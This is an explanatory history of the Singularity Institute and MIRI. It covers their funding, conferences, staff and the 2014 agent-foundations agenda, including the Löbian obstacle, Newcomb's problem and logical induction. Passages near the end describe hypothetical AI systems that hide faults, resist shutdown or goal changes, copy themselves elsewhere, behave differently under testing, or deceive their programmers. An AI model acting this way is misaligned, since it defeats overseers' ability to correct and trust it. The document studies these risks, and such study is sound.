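In 2011 contributions fell by 12%, to $664,211. The summer campaign accounted for $250,000 of this, or 38%, and half of that came from the 20 or so backers. In 2012 contributions rose to just over $1 million. Individual donors' totals for those two years are unknown, so it is unclear whether Thiel's share fell. The growing lists of backers suggest that the institute was finding more people who could give thousands of dollars. It had much less success with the wider public. In the spring of 2011 Helm lamented that its Facebook fundraising page ranked behind a charity for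 animals in Romania. The page had collected $9,606.01 in total, while Thiel had given 26 times that amount over the previous year.

At the end of 2011, the institute's plans to "diversify our funding sources" included applying for targeted grants and advertising a credit card that earned it a small commission.

### Did the large donors keep the institute alive?

In an early draft of his study, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart wrote that the institute could not have provided the services it did without Thiel's initial support, and that it would have to cut back if it lost any major donor. Some people go further and credit the campaigns with keeping the institute open, mainly because it had saved so little. Reinhart found that it had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but that its latest balance would not have covered a year at its current rate of spending.

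The institute was most exposed at the end of 2009. That November it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than the entire match Thiel had led four years earlier. Amy Willey, who had joined as an intern in September, found the theft. The institute made her chief compliance officer within weeks and chief operating officer the following April. It pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others, but in the spring of 2011 it had still not recovered most of the money. It later recovered some of it.

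The contractor had stolen roughly two-fifths of the institute's reserves. The 2010 tax return implies that the institute had net assets of about $170,000 at the end of 2009, and without the theft it would have had about $288,000. The remaining money would have covered a little over three months of spending at the 2010 rate. The winter challenge, with its $100,000 match, was running at the time and brought in more than the institute had in the bank.

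The next two years look less desperate. In 2010 the institute ended with a surplus of $270,229. Subtract Thiel's $250,000, and it would still have roughly broken even. On these figures his money that year did not pay for the existing staff and programmes so much as rebuild the savings that the institute had lost. Staff also told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had no immediate plans for more funding, which is not how people talk when they expect to close. (Muehlhauser later said that Murray's answers had misrepresented the institute's position.)

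In 2011 the institute spent $955,744, nearly 50% more than in 2010, and made a small loss. If it had raised nothing from the summer campaign and spent the same amount, it would have finished the year with about $180,000, or just over two months of spending. It could have got through 2011 but would have had to cut back early in 2012.

By 2011 the institute depended on its large donors more for its size and financial safety margin than for its survival. Early that year its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 a year between them. Ordinary donors gave $125,000 to the Tallinn–Evans campaign and another $125,000 that summer, not counting the backers' matching funds. Those donations would roughly have paid the four salaries. The institute had survived 2004 with about $32,000 in hand, and without its largest donors in 2011 it could probably have kept Yudkowsky and a few colleagues at work.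 But it would have lost most of the visiting fellows and had little room to hire.

This was less true in 2007, when three people gave most of the money and there were far fewer ordinary donors. If any two of those three had stopped giving, the institute would have lost most of its growth since moving to California.

### Donors on the board

By the spring of 2011 some large donors also had a formal say in how the institute was run. When readers of Reinhart's study asked what the institute had done to prevent another theft, a commenter who evidently knew its affairs replied that the board's membership had largely changed and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Board members could watch the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. Only the president and the chief operating officer could move money. The donors had therefore joined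 the board when the institute badly needed someone to check its accounts, and they may well have seen this as their main job.

The three donors held a majority of the board's five votes. The directors of an American charity normally approve its budget and appoint or dismiss its chief executive, so the donors could have outvoted Vassar and Yudkowsky on either matter by voting together. If they were still on the board that November, the institute could not have made Muehlhauser its executive director against their wishes. It is not known whether they ever used their majority against the founder.

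The commenter did not name the three. Evans and Kevin Fischer, who both backed the summer match, are plausible candidates because, according to ProPublica, they sat on the board in 2014. Evans chaired the board by then and was still a member ten years later.

No tax return from 2014 onwards lists Thiel as a director. His known post was on the advisory board, whose members usually have no vote. He could advise the institute and introduce it to other rich people, but his main leverage came from being able to stop giving.

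## What did the institute do with the money from 2006 to 2012?

When Thiel was one of its largest donors, the institute ran an annual conference, paid programmers to work on an open-source AI system, housed visiting students and paid Yudkowsky to write essays about how to think clearly. It spent little on mathematics, though a few people worked on theory, some of them for little more than room and board.

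### The Singularity Summits

Thiel moderated the first Summit, at Stanford University in May 2006, and Kurzweil gave the keynote. A Wikipedia article of the time, which a blogger reposted as *Singularity Institute* (2011), puts the audience at 1,300. That may be too high. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives the usual attendance as over 800, and the institute's own description in a talk notice from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA gives it as about 1,000. Reinhart had also heard that the 2010 Summit was the largest up to then.

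| Summit | Place | Audience | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | 1,300, perhaps too high | Cost $110,000, free entry |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | More than 700 expected | Cost $101,577, about half covered by tickets |
| October 2008 | San Jose | Unknown | Paid registration, matched by donors |
| October 2009 | New York | Larger than in 2008 | Unknown |
| August 2010 | San Francisco | Reportedly the largest so far | Income $158,891, with a surplus |
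| October 2011 | New York | More than 900 | Income up to $282,134 |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | Unknown | Income up to $295,086 |

The last three income figures are the institute's total programme earnings, as ProPublica reproduces them. Reinhart found that the Summit had supplied all such earnings until then, but the figures for 2011 and 2012 may include fees from the institute's rationality camps.

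The Summit therefore cost the institute and its sponsors a significant sum at first and covered its own costs from 2010. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky it was slightly revenue-positive. It is unclear whether they counted the time of Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, who earned about $50,000 a year and organised the event from 2010.

The Summit's value for finding donors is harder to establish. Reinhart argued that people who met there would go on to fund solutions to the problems they had heard about, but he had no figures. The Summit clearly attracted people to related projects. It also helped Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009, get to know academics who did not share all of the institute's views. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), he built relationships with the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist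 Max Tegmark, all of whom went on to write about the singularity or AI safety.

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

In September 2007, the month of the second Summit, Ben Goertzel became the institute's director of research. He was the chief executive of two companies, Novamente and Biomind, and he wanted to build AGI by writing software and seeing what it did.

Five months later the institute announced that it was sponsoring his project, OpenCog. Its newsletter, which a subscriber reposted as *singinst.org* (2008), described a free software framework on which different researchers could build and combine AI programs. The programs would share a database, held in the computer's memory, for representing knowledge. Researchers could plug in their own algorithms, for learning or reasoning for example, and a scheduler would control when each one ran. The organisers took Linux as one of their models.

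Goertzel had a separate design for an AGI, called OpenCog Prime, which used the framework and came with a roadmap. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the long-term goal was to accelerate the development of beneficial AGI, including tools for making it safe.

Three organisations supported the project. Novamente supplied the original code and contributed staff. The institute was a major source of cash, and from January 2008 it funded one full-time programmer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time programmer, Joel Pitt. Google paid eleven students to write code for the project that summer. About 30 people came to a developers' meeting in Mountain View in October, more than would have come without the interest created by the Summit.

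The institute's total spending on OpenCog is unknown. The cost of the two programmers presumably contributed to the institute's 2008 deficit, which Reinhart attributed to the institute spending a surplus from the year before.

OpenCog was hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 policy of starting no dangerous project without a proof that the result would be good. The institute argued in the newsletter that early versions would fall far short of AGI, so the deeper ethical questions would arise in practice only later. It also relayed an argument by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin that a broad community of developers can provide oversight that a small, insular team cannot. It conceded that openness would bring obvious risks as the system became more intelligent. The software of 2008 surely threatened nobody, but the old policy required the proof before the project began, and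 this reasoning postponed it until the system might be dangerous.

In an October 2010 essay published by the technology think tank IEET, Goertzel wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Vassar, which happened in early 2009. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel was still using his title at the Summit in October 2009, but eventually gave it up because he wasn't directing any of the institute's research. He said he had never directed any of it except OpenCog. He stayed on as an adviser and bore no obvious grudge.

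Goertzel seriously disagreed with the institute over what he called its "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. He accepted that AGI could kill everyone, but he had not found a clear argument that it was likely to, and he doubted that safety could feasibly be proved for any system practical to run. He wanted to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study how they behaved. He wrote that the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work because they accepted the Scary Idea. He was writing partly because readers influenced by the institute had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail.

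People at the institute later gave a more dismissive account. They said that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had simply thought it would be good to fund one of Goertzel's projects, a decision they came to regard as Emerson's mistake. By their account, the institute wanted credibility, because sceptics had said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, or had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. They said the sceptics were no more impressed after the institute sponsored some code and appointed a research director with a doctorate.

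The two accounts agree that this was Emerson's project and that it faded after he left. The institute's version understates the connection, since the institute had made Goertzel its head of research, at least on paper, and OpenCog listed it as a founding sponsor. But Goertzel admits that he directed none of the institute's other research, which partly supports its version. His departure therefore ended the institute's one attempt in these years to help build an AGI, but it did not end an existing programme of experiments.

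### Essays, a novel and LessWrong

Yudkowsky was meanwhile writing about rationality, by which he meant how people deceive themselves and how they might reason better. In April 2003, more than two years before Thiel's first match, he had already mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

Yudkowsky published the essays first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and then on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in February 2009. He finished the main series, known as the Sequences, that April. In February 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial fan fiction novel that taught the same ideas.

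The institute's 2009 tax return lists $83,934 in expenses for Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences, alongside the Summit and the visiting fellows. When Reinhart circulated *SIAI Fundraising*, he took this for a bonus, and at least one past donor was shocked. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary, which was about that amount. So the institute appears to have attributed its chief researcher's entire salary to the essays in its official account of the year. He may still have done other work, since a charity has to assign a salary somewhere and the essays were his most visible product. But an organisation that saw him chiefly as a mathematician would probably not have described his year this way.

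The writing brought in people and money. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first found it through LessWrong. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first heard of it through the Harry Potter novel, which suggests that a free story could achieve some of what a $100,000 conference could.

LessWrong also produced research that the institute did not have to pay for. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) pointed to a list of more than 50 pieces of original work from the site. These included Wei Dai's posts on a new decision theory and Benja Fallenstein's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Fallenstein, then a mathematics student in Vienna, became one of the institute's research associates that month.

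### The visiting fellows

The Visiting Fellows programme began in 2009, a year after the institute took its first summer interns. Vassar set it up with Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. Fellows stayed in the Bay Area for a few months, and the institute gave them free room and board and paid some of them $1,500 a month. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, which was more than twice Yudkowsky's salary.

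Staff told Karnofsky that the programme was mostly a way to have interesting people around for a while, and that the donations it brought in had almost covered its cost. If so, it was partly a way to raise money, though they did not say whether the donors were the fellows or people the fellows knew.

The institute's research was varied. Reinhart reproduced a list of ten papers and talks from 2009 by fellows and staff. Most were about forecasting AI or about its ethics and politics, such as "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". Only one title is plainly mathematical, that of Peter de Blanc's paper on when the expected utility of a universal AI converges. Expected utility is the sum used to score the AI's options, and it converges if it settles on a finite value. By early 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness and formalise a decision theory. They were also thinking about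 what the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars.

That version of the programme ended in March 2011, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" was due to take its place from June to mid-August.

### The institute in February 2011

Karnofsky's notes from the same interview are the clearest record of how the institute divided its effort, listing what each person was working on and roughly what they earned.

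| Person | Main work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Turning the Sequences into two books | $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar | Planning the Persistent Problems Group | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey | Operations | $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Getting the institute's ideas into academic publications, with Carl Shulman | $36,000 a year |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Papers and demonstrations for an AGI conference at Google | Room, board and $1,500 a month each |
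| Jasen Murray | Running the fellows programme | Room, board and $1,500 a month |

Vassar's Persistent Problems Group was the project furthest from AI. He wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the scientific literature on popular but badly understood subjects, such as nutrition. The staff presented it as a public service that would also show the institute's competence. They weren't sure whether it would remain part of the institute.

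None of the four full-time employees worked mainly on mathematics. Murray and Willey both commented on the notes before publication, and neither added mathematics to the description of those employees' work.

The staff put total expenses at around $500,000 a year, but the institute reported $644,669 on its 2010 tax return. The difference is almost certainly the cost of the Summit, which staff could leave out because the event paid for itself. Subtracting the Summit's income of $158,891, as a rough guide to its cost, leaves about $486,000. Of the staff's $500,000, roughly 45% went to the four salaries and 36% to the fellows, which left less than $100,000 for everything else.

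Theory still came first on the staff's list of the institute's broad aims. They said one of the main questions was how a program could keep rewriting itself "while holding a constant overall goal". Related work on decision theory concerned how an agent should choose, including when others can predict its choice. Marcello Herreshoff, a mathematician who had studied at Stanford, had worked on such problems with the institute from time to time since 2007. One supporter who evidently knew the organisation described his and Yudkowsky's AI work as a separate "box" from the Summit and the fellows. Yudkowsky was most secretive about this work, so outsiders may have underestimated it.

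By then the institute had shifted its official purpose toward theory. Until 2006 it told the tax authorities that it existed to create a Friendly AI. From 2010 it said it aimed "to develop the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI, to foster a research community and to improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology. Its spending had not yet changed to match. The staff regarded their work as preparation, and thought that building a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. They also admitted they had little to show outsiders, partly because they had changed direction so often.

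### Muehlhauser and the sale of the Summit

Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. The staff turned over quickly. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity, according to Muehlhauser in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and the institute hired Shulman as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development. Vassar left to start a personalised medicine company, which became MetaMed. Thiel put $500,000 into it, twice what he had given the institute in its best documented years.

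Many of Muehlhauser's changes were ordinary good management. In 2012, after eleven years of relying on donations, the institute built its first comprehensive donor database and began sending a regular newsletter. It also started to track the costs and expected benefits of its larger projects, rented an office in Berkeley and obtained free advertising from Google worth $40,000 a month.

He also separated the research from the institute's other work. The rationality training became the Center for Applied Rationality, an independent charity with its own money, and Salamon left to run it. The institute's strategic plan of August 2011 had made public-facing research the top priority. Muehlhauser reported that the institute produced more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, although journals had delayed some of them until 2013.

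In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz, who worked at Google, spent a week in Berkeley on a single mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The institute mainly wanted to find out whether the problem was tractable and how large a team should be, but the participants thought they had found enough for one to three papers. Barasz was also one of the eight donors who backed that winter's $115,000 match.

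Running the Summit was still one of the institute's priorities in August 2011. Later that year Singularity University, which taught courses on new technology, offered to buy the conference, and the two sides took about a year to agree. Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to give up its name because people might confuse it with the buyer's (MIRI, 2013). Muehlhauser credited Vassar with making the Summit worth buying and called the sale the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit.

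Neither side gave a price for the Summit. The institute's tax returns show nothing from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The returns do not identify the assets, and the 2013 figure could include investments. If both amounts were payments for the Summit, it sold for about $698,000, more than the institute received in donations in 2011.

Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had spent its first 12 years mostly building a movement, and that it could now turn to research because the movement was large enough to supply researchers. This was partly a fundraising pitch, but the accounts support his claim. Spending fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, the first year without the Summit or the rationality training. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team of Friendly AI researchers, and the institute kept asking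 donors to cover its daily costs.

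## What was the theoretical programme, and why did it not rest on experiments?

In April 2013, three months after changing its name, MIRI announced that it would cut back on public outreach and turn to "Friendly AI math research". It had decided this after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders (MIRI, 2013). It thought the Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge could now do the outreach better because they had the backing of famous universities.

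MIRI still had to decide what kind of research to do. It could have written clearer explanations of existing ideas, but Bostrom was about to publish a book that would do much of this. It could have studied strategy, meaning how AI was likely to develop and what people could do about it. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, but MIRI thought very few other people knew enough to contribute. The remaining option was to work out how to build a Friendly AI. Some of the problems in this area were philosophical and so confusing that nobody could state them precisely, while others were already precise enough to count as mathematics.

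MIRI chose the mathematics partly because outsiders could help with it. A mathematician can understand a precise problem quickly and may enjoy working on it without sharing any of MIRI's worries about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. The work was also cheap. MIRI planned workshops for four to eight people at about $5,000 each. It was in no hurry to hire, partly because money was short and partly because it first wanted to learn which ways of working produced results.

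Some outsiders were unconvinced. That October Karnofsky and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. According to MIRI's (2014) transcript, Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other MIRI's strategy was bad, though he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

### The agenda of 2014

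The fullest answer came in December 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's technical agenda. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to give it good goals, and how to make sure it lets its programmers correct their mistakes. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), six supporting papers covered the details. The agenda's topics were these:

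| Topic | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | An agent that wants diamonds must still recognise them after it revises its physics |
| Decision theory | Which of the available actions is best? | An agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should an agent be in a mathematical claim it has not checked? | A distant digit of pi |
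| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | An AI considers rewriting its own code |
| Corrigibility | How can designers build an agent that accepts correction? | A shutdown button that the agent neither presses nor guards |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | An agent trained on pictures of happy people might build smiling puppets |

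The usual mathematical models of intelligence left out the first of these difficulties. In AIXI, a theoretical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it, as a player does with a video game. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world, where it can damage or alter its own machinery. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reorganised MIRI's agenda around this problem. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand.

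In 2016 MIRI retitled the agenda. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), gave the research the name it still has.

### Can an agent trust its successor?

The clearest mathematical result concerns an AI that builds its own successor, either a new machine or a rewritten version of itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied a simple model of such an AI in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust proposes an alternative, and must attach a mathematical proof that it will turn out at least as well as the default. The agent acts on the proposal if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default action.

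Call an action safe if it is at least as good as the default. Now suppose the proposal is to build a successor that works in the same way. The agent has to reason as follows:

1. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that the new action is safe.
2. The agent can't check those proofs in advance, because it doesn't know what the successor will do. If it could predict every action, the successor would be no smarter than the agent.
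3. The agent therefore needs a general principle: whenever the successor can prove that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
4. The agent acts only on proofs, so it must prove this principle too. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

The last step is difficult because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S is provable here, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though people who accept its axioms normally believe this.

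The proof starts by constructing a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Assume that the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", and reason inside it. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove what L means, and it can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these it can prove S, so by the assumption S is true. Thus if L is provable, then S is true, which is L itself. So L is provable, and S follows.

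If S is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931. The agent faces the same limit. To prove the general principle, it would first have to prove that every action open to its successor is at least as good as doing nothing, which is absurd because some actions are terrible. So it refuses to build a successor exactly as careful as itself, even when its programmers can see that the change is harmless. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle.

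The designers could add the principle as an extra axiom, but the result would be worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagined an agent whose only goal is that somebody should press a certain button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button gets pressed later. Because it trusts its own future proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. The same obstacle that blocks safe rewrites prevents an agent using the standard axioms of mathematics from justifying the delay, so that agent presses the button at once.

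### Partial escapes

The simplest workaround uses a series of systems. The lowest is ordinary set theory, and each system above it adds an axiom stating that the one below is reliable. An agent using the seventh system above set theory can trust a successor using the sixth, which can trust one using the fifth, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agents reach ordinary set theory and can't justify another. Each successor also reasons with weaker mathematics than its parent, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements.

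Fallenstein found a better version in 2013, with an endless sequence of sound systems in which each trusts the next. It works only for claims that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". These include much of what a safety engineer would want to prove, and an agent using this version could justify any number of rewrites. An earlier construction by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also allowed endless rewriting, but it had a serious flaw, because agents using it came to believe falsely that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

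Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also included a method in which trust depends on a number k that the agent doesn't know. The agent trusts its successor as long as k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. Its designers can show that the reasoning works however large k is, so trust need never run out, but it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a think tank, reported on a team that tried to implement a related idea, "model polymorphism", in software. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype would require, but it didn't report a finished agent.

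Replacing proofs with probabilities seemed promising too. The November 2012 workshop had produced a logic that lets a system assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. Fallenstein then found that an agent using it could put off pressing the button in almost the same way. This matters because critics could otherwise easily dismiss the problem as a product of formal proofs, which few real programs use to make decisions. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and the mistake with the button requires only that an agent trust its later self enough.

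They concluded in 2014 that there was still no fully satisfying solution. They had also shown that the obstacle affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s, helps to explain why MIRI, a group worried about dangerous machines, studied decision theory. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor that is right 99% of the time forecast your choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

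| Choice | If the predictor is right (99%) | If it is wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

People who take only the closed box get $979,000 more on average. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. But there is a respectable argument for taking both. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that, so taking both gets you an extra $1,000 either way. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, and people who follow it usually end up with $1,000.

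People rarely meet such a predictor, but a computer program might, because someone else can read its code or run a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither program can influence the other, so under causal decision theory both should defect. Yet they are bound to make the same choice, and a program that took this into account would cooperate. It is hard to say exactly when such reasoning applies. The other program might use the same method written in a different programming language, or it might match the first one's choices only 98% of the time.

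The problem also bears on whether an agent will stay as its designers made it. An agent that follows causal decision theory might learn tonight that the predictor will examine it tomorrow. By its own standards, it should then rewrite itself tonight into an agent that takes one box, because doing so would cause a different prediction. Any reassuring properties its designers had proved about the original agent might not hold for the new one.

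MIRI's researchers were interested in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong. Under this theory, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. An agent that follows the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it also makes stranger choices. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so under the theory you should hand over the $10 even after you have seen heads and know you will get nothing for it.

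Work on these puzzles produced at least one striking theorem. Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and Patrick LaVictoire studied programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One simple program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor, that implication is enough to make "both cooperate" provable. A program that always defects still cannot exploit them.

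It is less clear that any of this was urgent. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a system with the wrong decision theory could act badly even if its goals were good, but they gave no case of a realistic AI doing serious harm as a result. They also accepted that flawed methods might be good enough to produce an AI smarter than humans. Their example of a program facing its own copy has become less exotic since 2014, because companies now routinely run many copies of one model at once. But better decision theory may not change how those models behave, since nobody programs a decision theory into them.

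### The digits of pi

The agenda's third topic is what to believe about the result of a calculation nobody has done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly rational reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

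The theory in effect assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows, which no computer does. An AI thinking about what a long program will do is usually uncertain in the same way as someone wondering about a distant digit. This includes an agent thinking about its successor's code.

Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Traders buy and sell these shares while a theorem-proving program slowly settles which statements are true. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

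For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits of pi. A trader can sell a share in each claim. About one claim in ten turns out to be true and costs the trader $1, so the trader makes an average of 5 cents a share, and the total profit grows without limit. The reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents to stop the losses. The same argument forces the reasoner to learn any pattern that a trader can spot efficiently.

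The paper gave an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that many other desirable properties follow from it. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed 12 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from such a reasoner. They had designed the algorithm for only two of them, that a computer can run it and that traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten followed. One of these is a form of self-trust, in which the reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones but avoids the usual paradoxes.

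This was probably the programme's best result. It solved much of a problem that the agenda had listed as open less than two years earlier, and it connected questions that people had studied separately for decades. But the paper called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and many of its guarantees hold only in the very long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. It also makes no decisions, so it could not serve as a safer AI on its own.

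### Why not run experiments?

Soares and Fallenstein saw value in experiments but thought the ones that mattered were not yet possible. Nobody in 2014 had a working design for an AI smarter than humans, and they accepted that one might be a century away. In the meantime, researchers could at least work out what such a system ought to do.

MIRI's researchers compared their task to early work on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position doesn't dictate the next move the way one step of a calculation dictates the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer can finish that search, but it gave programmers an ideal to approximate with practical shortcuts. The researchers wanted to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

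But Shannon already knew the rules of chess, whereas MIRI was trying to describe machines that nobody had built, without knowing which of their features would matter. A reader of the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* made a similar objection, arguing that safety and capability "must co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein accepted in the agenda that the work might prove irrelevant, but argued that it was still wiser to begin early than to try to produce all the theory at the last minute.

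The reader's objection has become much stronger since then. The most capable AI systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. They contain no list of axioms that a successor could inspect, and no explicit goal that a mathematician could write down. Researchers can also run experiments that were out of reach in 2014, such as training a language model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether a safety method finds it, or testing whether a model resists changes to its goals. MIRI could only predict such resistance from general principles. These experiments don't refute the theory, and some of them test ideas that MIRI took seriously early on, above all corrigibility. But a lack of anything to test is no longer a reason to work only on mathematics.

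MIRI began to adjust before most of this was possible. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which would take about half of its researchers' time. This agenda still concerned principles for designing future systems, but it started from the kind of AI that other people were building.

Soares and Fallenstein had a second reason not to rely on experiments, which would apply even if they had systems to test. A superintelligent AI that went wrong might hide the fact, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, so its designers might not get another try. Successful tests would not be enough, because the AI might behave differently once it had more options. Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which researchers used a program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit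 used tracks on the board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this solution in a simulation that left out those computers.

The circuit example also shows a weakness of proofs, which are certain only about the thing they describe. A proof about the circuit would have rested on a simplified description that probably left out the radio signals too. The agenda partly anticipated this, saying that engineers would also need to understand why a practical system matches the abstract problem, and that this work would have to wait. But that leaves the hardest step to be done with the real system, when a mistake might be fatal.

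A more common reply is that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people survive, and engineers can learn from those failures. Most technologies become safe this way, which is a strong reason to experiment. It works less well if a more capable AI fails in new ways, or can tell when somebody is testing it. I think the agenda's warning has lasted better than its method, because nobody has shown how to infer from good behaviour in tests that a much more capable system will behave well outside them.

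The agenda's third reason was that hardly anybody else was doing this work. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which means using proofs to show that software does what it should, because many researchers already studied it. They looked for problems that ordinary AI research might never solve, and a few mathematicians could make progress on those without a large laboratory. They also left out work that people could safely hand over to early AI systems. Safeguards against deception could not be handed over, because a machine with a motive to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design them.

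However, researchers may neglect a field because it is unpromising, and MIRI chose its problems partly because they were easy to state. MIRI said it put off the philosophical questions in 2013 because good work on them was hard to buy. Gowers's comment showed that the mathematics could interest a mathematician, but it didn't show that the work would make AI safer. The argument about delegation is also weaker now for theorems, because AI systems can prove difficult ones and a computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. People still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

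### The work in 2025 and 2026

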